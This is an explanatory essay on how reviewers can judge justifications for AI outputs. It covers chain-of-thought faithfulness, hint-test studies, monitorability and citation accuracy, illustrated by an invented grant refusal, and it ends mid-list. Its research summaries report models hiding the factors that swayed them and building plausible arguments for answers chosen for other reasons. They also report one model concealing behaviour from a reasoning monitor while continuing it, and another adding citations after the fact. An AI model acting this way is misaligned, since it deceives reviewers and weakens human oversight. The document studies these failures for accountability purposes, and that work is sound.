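# What counts as a reviewable justification for an AI system's output

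## What a reviewer asks of a justification

A justification of an AI system's output is whatever someone offers to show that the output was right, lawful or reasonable to act on. It may be a paragraph of reasoning, a link to a regulation, a log file or a calculation anyone can repeat. The reviewer is whoever has to judge the output afterwards: an auditor, a court, a regulator, the official who signs the decision, or the person it affects.

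Organisations already use automated systems to help make decisions in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment, among other fields (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*). Some of these systems apply explicit rules, and others are statistical models that turn facts about a person into a score. Officials can now also use general-purpose AI, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. An assistant of this kind can read a claim file and write a recommendation with reasons. Most such systems only recommend, and a person may follow the recommendation or ignore it (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*). That person needs grounds for either choice.

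In an invented case, a public body pays a grant, and its rules bar anyone with savings above 16,000 euros. Injury compensation does not count as savings unless the claimant received it more than 12 months before the claim. Ms A has 18,000 euros, including 5,000 in injury compensation that she received 8 months ago. The compensation is recent enough not to count, so her countable savings are 13,000 euros and she qualifies. The official handling her claim asks an AI assistant for advice, and it recommends refusing the grant.

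### Cause, support and responsibility

"Why did the system say that?" is the natural thing for Ms A to ask, and it runs three questions together.

She may be asking what caused the output. Perhaps the assistant compared the full 18,000 euros with the limit without considering the exception, or considered the exception but used a wrong date. Or perhaps something irrelevant under the rules, such as her address, changed the result. The cause is a fact about the computation, whether or not anyone discovers it.

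She may instead be asking what supports the output, that is, whether the rules and her circumstances call for a refusal. The answer depends on the regulation, her bank statement and the date of the compensation payment, not on how the recommendation was produced.

Or she wants to know who answers for it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* defines one party as accountable to another for its conduct if it owes the other a justification and may face a sanction when the other finds that justification inadequate. A program can't be fined or dismissed, so the accountable party has to be the public body, the official who signs, or perhaps the supplier. Cobbe and colleagues add that different audiences (courts, regulators, elected representatives, professional peers, the public) need different information. They also warn that problems often begin outside the model, in the purpose an organisation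 uses it for or in the assumptions of its designers. In Ms A's case, a colleague might have typed the wrong payment date into the file, and an account of the model alone would not reveal that.

### How a language model produces text

The question about causes is hard to answer for a language model, the kind of program behind most AI assistants, because of how the model produces text. Software first cuts the input (the claim, the rules, the official's request) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of layers. Each layer combines them, by multiplication and addition, with fixed numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of these. The last layer produces a probability for every token the model could write next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text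 and repeats the calculation for the next token. The model produces the word "refuse" in this way, as well as every word of any reasons that accompany it.

During training, software rather than a person sets the model's weights. It runs the model over very large amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later rounds of training adjust them again to favour useful answers. No single weight therefore holds the 16,000-euro limit or the 12-month exception. Whatever the model has learned about savings and dates is spread across a great many weights, which also affect outputs on quite different subjects. The numbers the model computes for a particular input, called activations, are little easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares them to neural activity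 in the brain, in that they carry what the model is processing but people cannot easily decode them. An official who printed every number involved in Ms A's refusal would not find anything recognisable as a reason for it.

### Faithful and plausible

People can't read the numbers a model computes with, so they rely on a more readable account of what happened, which can be good in two ways. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on methods for interpreting language software, calls an account plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A justification can therefore be plausible without being faithful.

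They give the example of a program that writes explanations for another program's decisions. These explanations can be plausible without being faithful. The developers train the program on explanations written by people, so it learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in that training ties its text to what the other program did. In another of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge gives it unwarranted legal weight.

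Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure whether the explanations are faithful to the model's processing. Raters would not need an explanation if they already understood the model, so they are rating how convincing the text is. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the tool because odd-looking highlights go with wrong answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

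Reviewers have to test faithfulness on the model instead. One common test is to remove the parts of the input that the account presents as decisive and check whether the output changes. If a justification attributes Ms A's refusal to her savings, someone who can run the assistant could lower the savings in the file to 10,000 euros and try again. A second refusal would count heavily against the justification. An approval would count for it, but less heavily, because savings might affect the output in a different way from the one stated. Any account short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find a counterexample to a claim of perfect faithfulness. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an account is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input.

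### Explanation, justification and two kinds of reason

An account of why Ms A was refused the grant can be completely faithful without showing that the refusal was legitimate. Tajouri and colleagues report that Henin and Le Métayer (2021) distinguish explanations, which are descriptive and intrinsic and convey knowledge about a system, from justifications, which are normative and extrinsic and measure the outcome against something outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. "The total of 18,000 euros was above 16,000" would be an explanation, if true. An argument from the savings rule, including its exception, would be a justification in this strict sense. Tajouri and colleagues note that a technical explanation also serves as a justification when someone uses it to convince a person that the outcome is legitimate, though it may serve that purpose badly.

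One case study is Parcoursup, the French national platform for university admissions. The education ministry offers technical help with the platform and regards its algorithm as lawful, but rejected applicants tend to want to know why a good school record did not earn them a place. Regional authorities receive about 23,000 appeals a year. A single department may receive another 500 to 1,000, to which universities often send standardised replies. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, claim more generally that people affected by a decision ask both how the outcome came about and why it is right, and that most technical methods address only the first question.

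Philosophers draw a related distinction between normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The case for the tax would be just as good, but it would not be her reason for introducing it. The entry adds a third kind, the reason that explains an action. Othello kills Desdemona over her supposed infidelity, but she was faithful, so the fact that he believed otherwise explains the killing. The explanatory kind is enough for software, because a reviewer can ask which inputs and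 steps produced a language model's output without deciding whether the model can have motives.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use the pair to argue that people subject to automated decisions need normative reasons but not the others. They say trust does not require understanding, since doctors and patients trusted paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it works. They add that understanding does not guarantee trust. If a transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs marked down patients who drive red sports cars, people would lose trust in it precisely because they understood it. They also cite American courts, where an appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and does not try to find out what really motivated the trial judge.

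The argument makes a persuasive case that Ms A is first owed a reading of the savings rule that fits her facts, but a weaker case for ignoring causes altogether. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. In one of their examples, an algorithm puts 50 white patients, all over 50 and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all aged 30 or under and in good health, in a queue for kidneys. They find this hard to justify, but concede that one could try if coin flips had determined every place. Whether they did is a question about what caused the queue, so a justification that appeals to a fair procedure needs a faithful account of that procedure.

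A stated reason may also be chosen for its effect on the reviewer. Tajouri and colleagues describe an employer whose software rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The employer says this supports the local economy, but the real purpose may be to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Supporting the local economy is a respectable reason, so a reviewer who checks only for respectability would not detect a hidden purpose. Legal systems differ in how far they require the stated reason to be the real one.

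Tajouri and colleagues also differ from Henin and Le Métayer in holding that a justification need not refer to an external norm and succeeds when its recipient can endorse the reasons. This captures something about legitimacy, but it is a poor guide to whether an output was right. A well-written letter could persuade Ms A to accept the refusal of a grant she was entitled to.

### Three tests and six candidates

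A reviewer can put three tests to anything that someone offers as a justification.

1. Can a reviewer check it? A justification is reviewable if a reviewer with stated access and effort could find out that it is false or insufficient. Access may mean the output alone, the ability to run the model, or its weights; effort may mean an official's ten minutes or a laboratory's month. More material does not always help. Cobbe and colleagues, who take the idea of reviewability from English administrative law and apply it to whole decision processes, warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can itself make a process opaque.
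2. Is it faithful? The test concerns what produced the output, and a convincing text does not pass it by being convincing.
3. Does it show that the output was right? Muralidharan and Savulescu call a similar property "algorithmic justifiability", the ability of an algorithm to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. For the grant, "right" means what the rules require. For a kidney queue people also dispute the standard itself, and then the justification has to defend the standard too.

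A justification can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the assistant says it refused Ms A's claim because her savings of 18,000 euros exceed the limit, and this comparison did produce the refusal. The reason is faithful, and an official with the file and the regulation can check it, but it does not show that the refusal was right, because it leaves out the exception. If the compensation payment had instead been made 14 months before the claim, all 18,000 euros would count and the refusal would be correct. The same reason would then be a good ground for the refusal, even if her address had actually produced it.

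The refusal could reach the official with any of six things attached:

- Written reasoning, such as a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Here it would lead in sentences from Ms A's savings to the refusal.
- Cited sources, for example a link to the paragraph of the regulation that sets the savings limit.
- A provenance record, which lists the data, model version and processing steps behind the output, including the edition of the regulation that the assistant retrieved.
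- A rule trace, which lists the explicit rules a program applied and the facts that triggered each.
- A mechanistic explanation, which is an account of the internal parts of the neural network that caused the output, tested by changing those parts.
- A direct check of the output, in which someone works out the countable savings afresh from the file and the rules and compares the result with the recommendation.

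## Written reasoning as the justification

Most current assistants write out some reasoning before they answer, so using it as the justification takes little extra work, and an official can read it without technical help. Researchers also often treat this text as a way to interpret the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought did so, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

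### When a model needs the text

The best argument for relying on the written reasoning is that a language model needs it for long calculations. The model produces each token in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass, which allows only a limited number of sequential steps. When a task needs more steps than that, the model has to do some of the work in the text, writing down intermediate results and using them later, much as a person does in long division. Anyone reading that text is therefore reading part of the computation.

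METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers that are hard to guess, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out. For example, an invented email set a brainteaser and explained that the answer to the maths problem was the brainteaser's solution plus four. METR also asked each model to decode the clues without written reasoning. If the model then got the answer 1% of the time or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

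METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of that kind. In only three did the written reasoning plausibly omit both the decoding steps and any mention of the clue, and METR thinks it may have mislabelled those three. It then had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the solver had really solved the problem. Across all clues, including easy ones, o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. Specialists spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models hide their use of the clue, but the resulting reasoning was strange enough to reveal it.

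The figure of three runs rests on a lenient standard, though. A text passes if it shows every major step or mentions the clue. METR illustrates this with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and an invented reasoning text in which the model reports a dream where it had to multiply 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The text passes because it shows all the arithmetic, although its account of where the numbers came from is false. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the models were not reliable even on hard clues. The lenient standard suits METR's purpose of catching a model that is planning something like sabotage, since the odd arithmetic would alert a monitor. It suits a reviewer of decisions less well, because whether a refusal is justified may depend on whether a figure came from the bank statement or from somewhere else.

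METR also limits its conclusion to behaviour that requires some reasoning. It warns that simple influences, such as an applicant's protected characteristics in a CV review, may not appear in the written reasoning. Many routine administrative decisions are similarly simple. A current model can probably subtract 5,000 from 18,000 and compare the result with 16,000 in a single pass, so the real grounds for Ms A's refusal need not appear in what it writes.

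Extra text can help a model without describing what the model computes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave 13 models meaningless filler text in place of written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% correct on one of two tasks, while GPT-5.2 gained 3 points on one and lost 2.3 on the other. The scores for both models may be biased, because their providers do not let outsiders insert text at the start of a model's answer. Extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, and some models can evidently use it regardless of the tokens' content.

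### What training rewards

To teach a model to reason in writing, developers usually have it imitate worked solutions and then apply reinforcement learning. They give it many problems whose answers software can check, such as maths and coding tasks, and adjust its weights to make the text that preceded a correct answer more likely. This favours text that helps the model reach a correct answer, such as an intermediate total. A sentence such as "I leaned towards refusal because of a colleague's note" doesn't help make the answer correct, so the training doesn't tend to preserve it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives this as one likely cause of omissions, since the statements in a chain of thought mostly serve a function and mentioning some factors may bring no benefit.

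Developers could try to reward full disclosure, but they would need to know which factors had influenced each answer, and usually nobody does. If they instead penalise suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may stop writing the suspicious text and carry on with the behaviour, as Baker and colleagues (2025) found when they trained a model against a monitor of its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) records that the company continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. This avoids one cause of misleading reasoning but doesn't make the reasoning complete.

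### The hint test

To find out how often reasoning text leaves out something that mattered, researchers plant an influence themselves and look for it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (C)".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
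4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 300 of 1,000 questions and its text mentions the hint in 75 of those cases, the rate is 25%. Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, although it measures only how often the text discloses one factor.

Some of the 300 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because the software picks tokens partly at random. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports such accidental switches on around 1% to 5% of questions, compared with switches on 10% to 30% when its hints were present. The raw rate is too low because it counts accidental switches as failures to mention the hint, even though the model never used it. The usual correction assumes that accidental switches land equally often on every option. Suppose each question has four options, and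 40 answers in the example switched to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That makes 20 accidental switches per option, so about 20 of the 300 were probably accidents too. The corrected rate is 75 out of 280, or 27%. In general, the correction divides the raw rate by 1 − *q*/((*n* − 2)*p*), where *n* is the number of options, *p* is the share of questions that switch to the hinted option and *q* is the share that switch to some other option.

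METR objects that accidental answer changes are not spread so evenly. It ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 science questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If a hint points to the correct answer, many changes attributed to it would therefore have happened anyway. *CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using open-ended questions that the model already answers correctly and hints that point to a wrong answer, which the model is unlikely to reach by chance.

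### What the tests found

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the bias shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When the models used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%, averaged over all types of hint. The rates were lower on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

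The Anthropic team also tested whether more reinforcement learning on difficult maths and coding problems would increase disclosure of the hints. Disclosure rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the team rewarded a model for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings the hint appeared in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time. Often the reasoning contained an argument for the wrong answer instead. This is the most troubling result for a reviewer, because the reward had produced plausible-looking arguments for answers the model chose for other reasons.

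These percentages vary with the test and how it is scored. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights. The share of texts that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to R1 and a broader definition of a mention all contributed. The definition can change the results a great deal. Young's main results use a language model as the judge, but he also scored the same texts with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% and came seventh under the first method, and scored 98.9% and came first under the second. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he concludes that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, is not an objective property of a model. A reviewer can therefore learn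 little from a single rate quoted by a supplier. The finding that models sometimes omit the hint is more reliable, since even the best model in Young's test left it out in about one case in ten.

How often a model mentions an influence also depends on the kind of influence. By the main judge's count, the models Young tested mentioned a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but mentioned being told that they had given the hinted answer before only 35.5% of the time. He also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. If that pattern holds more widely, reviewers would be least likely to see the shortcuts that happened to give the right answer.

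So far, "the text" has meant the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but someone reading a decision may see only the answer and the reasons it gives. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models had given the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Reasoning text | Visible answer | Cases | Share |
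|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 48 | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who saw only the answer would find the hint mentioned in about a third of cases, compared with almost nine out of ten if they could also read the reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. These figures come from a keyword search, which misses paraphrases and counts ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation" wherever they appear. Those errors could hardly explain such a large gap, so the reasons given in an answer are a much worse record of what influenced it than the reasoning that came before.

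### Does an omitted hint matter?

Chen and colleagues raised the possibility that a hint's absence from the text tells us little about harder cases, because following a hint takes almost no reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini models by using hints that required a calculation to reveal the answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated that test on 11 models from six families. They measured the share of questions on which a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus the share on which it chose that answer when given no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the difficult hints, but almost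 always disclosed them in its text.

The reply is right about hard tasks, with two reservations. First, Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models were unable to decode the difficult hints or just less inclined to act on them once they had to spell out the working. Second, which tasks are hard depends on the model. Most of the models needed written working to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely needed it, gaining at most 12 points of accuracy. As models get better at working silently, they will need the text for fewer tasks. Encouragingly, Dhoot and colleagues found that models mostly mentioned hints they could have decoded silently, although the researchers think this habit could disappear under training that penalises what a monitor finds.

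All 11 models in the 2026 study, including Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, so the test can still be used on recent models. That had been in doubt because Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported in September 2025 that the company had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness, as its recent models no longer regularly showed the misbehaviour that such tests rely on.

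Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no readable text can cover a model's whole computation. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the texts failed. They then generated up to 16 texts for each question and counted the question as a success if any text mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's success rate came close to 90%, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in data attached to the question, generating more texts made little difference.

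This is a fair point about what the word "unfaithful" should mean, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. If each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 90% of the time, but the official has only one text. Zaman and Srivastava's other evidence is more useful. They found that a text that didn't mention the hint could still carry part of its effect, because the hint changed the reasoning, which changed the answer. Such a text leaves out the hint that influenced it, but it is a real step towards the answer rather than a post hoc reason, which is produced after the decision and plays no part in making it.

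Training can push a model towards text of that sort. The developer of OLMo-3 publishes versions of the model from several stages of its training, and Dhoot and colleagues tested four of them with simple hints that planted an answer. The version that had learned to imitate worked reasoning followed hints most often but also disclosed them most. Many of its texts reached the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly adopted the planted answer. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, the model followed fewer hints but was less open about the ones it followed. It tended to rework the argument until it reached the planted answer and to present the result as its own. Reinforcement learning for correct answers reduced hint-following further but did not restore the openness. OLMo-3 is only one family of models, and other training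 recipes may have different effects.

### What outsiders can read at the end of 2026

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, the Qwen models Young tested or gpt-oss-120b, can read the raw reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give outsiders a summary of the reasoning for their leading closed models, though some older Claude models showed the full text. If a summary doesn't mention a factor, the reader can't tell whether it was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. The same uncertainty probably affects published tests of closed models, including the figure for GPT-5.5 above.

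Asking the model to explain itself step by step does not solve this problem. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4, for direct answers with no visible reasoning. The models produced hidden reasoning on 51.7% to 100% of queries, depending on the model and the questions. When such a model writes out its steps on request, it may therefore have already done other reasoning that the reader never sees.

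The raw text may itself be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. Forkast attributes the decline to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This undercuts the argument from necessity, because a model that can take more steps without writing them down has less need to write out its reasoning. METR had listed a change of architecture as one reason its findings could stop holding.

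Forkast also reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 16.1% on controlling the content of its reasoning text, and Astra scored 60.9%. OpenAI accepts in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence so far comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. An official handling grants does not face that kind of adversary. But if a model can write its reasoning as instructed, a reviewer has less reason to treat the text as a by-product of the computation. Studies of models' internal workings have also found stated steps that differ from the real ones.

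Suppose the file on Ms A's claim contains a colleague's note, "looks over the limit to me", and the assistant writes that her savings of 18,000 euros exceed 16,000 and recommends refusal. The official can spot the missing exception in a few minutes, so the text is useful for catching a bad argument. But the official can't tell from the text whether the note affected the recommendation, because reasoning text often omits simple influences such as a professional opinion in the file. To find out, someone would have to run the claim several times with the note and several times without it.

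## Cited sources as the justification

If the assistant links to the paragraph of the regulation that sets the savings limit, the official can read the rule instead of wondering about the model. When a student guesses the answer to a legal question but cites the right statute, the guess doesn't weaken the statute's authority. Ms A could also open the link at home without technical help, and a court could open it a year later without access to the assistant. Anyone who agrees with Babic and colleagues that people need normative reasons for decisions about them should therefore prefer a cited rule to a chain of thought.

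Such citations usually come from retrieval-augmented generation. A search program looks through the web or a collection, such as a public body's own guidance, for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers that point to particular passages. It produces the markers token by token, like the rest of the text, so a marker doesn't record which passage the model relied on. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026), a study of one model's internal workings as it cited, points out that a model can answer from what it learned in training and then add a citation that is merely plausible.

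### Three checks and what they cost

A reviewer can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim (citation correctness), and whether the model used it to produce the claim (citation faithfulness).

| Check | Who can do it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Anyone | Seconds, and software can do most of it |
| The source supports the claim | Anyone who can open and understand the source | Minutes for a short passage, much longer for a whole regulation |
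| The model used the source | Someone who can change the documents and run the system again | At least one new answer for each claim |

### Invented sources

The problem became famous in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material, *AI Hallucination Cases*. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that it held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 by mid-November 2026. The database is mostly limited to decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it misses filings that nobody caught.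 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the UK alone by late October 2026.

Fabricated references are also becoming more common in scientific papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reviews a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

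These counts depend on how many people use AI and how many of them check its work, as well as on how often the tools invent things. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured the tools directly by collecting the web addresses that ten systems, now superseded, had cited. They classed an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web, had no copy from any date. By that definition, each system invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses it cited. Deep-research tools, which run many searches and write a long report, had a higher rate (10.7%) than models with ordinary web search (4.8%). Google's deep-research tool accounts for the gap, since it invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

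Broken links take little work to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while answering. The share of the models' links that failed fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%.

Newer tools may rarely invent citations. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven deep-research agents on finding older papers about how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no citations in five runs each. But even the best agent missed about half of the papers on an expert list, and checking the citations it supplied would not reveal the missing ones. Also, 37% of the real papers the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall, so many readers could confirm that these papers existed but could not read them.

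### Real sources that don't support the claim

Courts also see real cases described falsely. Charlotin's entry for one UK immigration case lists one invented authority and four misrepresented ones. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer admitted having used AI to revise it and filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. Research tools built for lawyers also hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that put the rate for retrieval-based legal tools at 17% to 33%.

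*OpenBioRQ* (2026) measures how often citations in biomedical answers are real but do not support the claim. For most models, almost all citations were real. Two AI judges read the title and abstract of each cited paper. One found that 15.9% of the papers did not support the claim at all, and the other found 10.6%. The first judge found that only 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations fully supported the claim, while another 45.8% partly supported it. The true rates of support may be higher, because the support could be in the body of a paper, which the judges did not read.

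An exact quotation lets the reader check a claim's support more quickly, without searching the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four American clinical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to each claim. Software compared the wording with the guideline, and an AI judge decided whether the quotation supported every point of the claim. The judge agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. Claude Opus 5 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5.4 supplied verbatim quotations for 98.3% of its claims, and the quotations fully supported 75.6%.

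Most of the shortfall came from quotations that covered only part of a claim. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation included only the drug and the dose, not the starting date. When the judge searched everything the model had read, it found full support for 85.1% of Opus 5's claims. So the model had usually quoted too little rather than made something up, but a clinician who reads only the quotation can't tell which happened.

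*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives a similar example from deep research. A tool cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for a billion-dollar investment in AI and for the claim that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income. The release confirmed the investment, but the percentage came from other documents the tool had read and not cited.

Quotation checks of this kind can also cover evidence about a person. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) used a language model to assess 216 synthetic job-interview answers on three criteria each, 648 assessments in all. The model had to quote the words it relied on, and software looked for them in the candidate's answer. The quotation passed this check in 608 assessments and failed in 6. The other 34 did not need a quotation.

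That success made little difference to the recommendations. With the check, 8 of 195 definite recommendations disagreed with the reference judgments, compared with 9 of 200 without it. In an earlier round, the number of disagreements stayed at 26. The reference judgments came mostly from AI, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Still, a small effect is unsurprising because, as Alsayed notes, an authentic quotation can be irrelevant, ambiguous or too thin to support the assessment. For example, a candidate may really have said "I restarted the server", but that is poor evidence that the candidate can diagnose faults.

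### What a correct citation can hide

Suppose the assistant writes that savings above 16,000 euros bar a claimant from the grant, and links to the paragraph that sets the limit. It also accurately quotes the 18,000 euro balance on Ms A's bank statement. Both citations support what the assistant wrote, but the refusal is still wrong because another paragraph makes an exception for recent injury compensation. To discover this, the official has to look for something the assistant did not cite.

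Current research tools often leave out qualifications in this way. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the cited documents as a whole warrant. They had one AI agent search the documents behind each report for evidence supporting a conclusion, and another search for anything that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored the smoothing from 1 to 5.

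Across four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol with web search scored 3 or more, the study's threshold for materially misleading, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One AI judge gave all the ratings, but the differences between systems are large. The problem may arise partly because the tools don't read enough. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

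A reviewer can use the same method to search the regulation for anything that might defeat the conclusion. The official would then read the exceptions as well as the linked paragraph, so a check that takes a minute for the citation alone may take half an hour.

### Whether the model used the source

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues introduced the distinction between correct and faithful citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" because it read this in a retrieved document, or because it learned it in training and then found a document that agrees. It cites the same document either way. They call the second case post-rationalization,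 which is a form of post hoc reason.

Researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to cite sources. They took a few words from the model's answer, added them to a different document, and asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

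Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this planting probe with a control that the original lacked. Their version has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of its sentences, choosing the four with the most letters, and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
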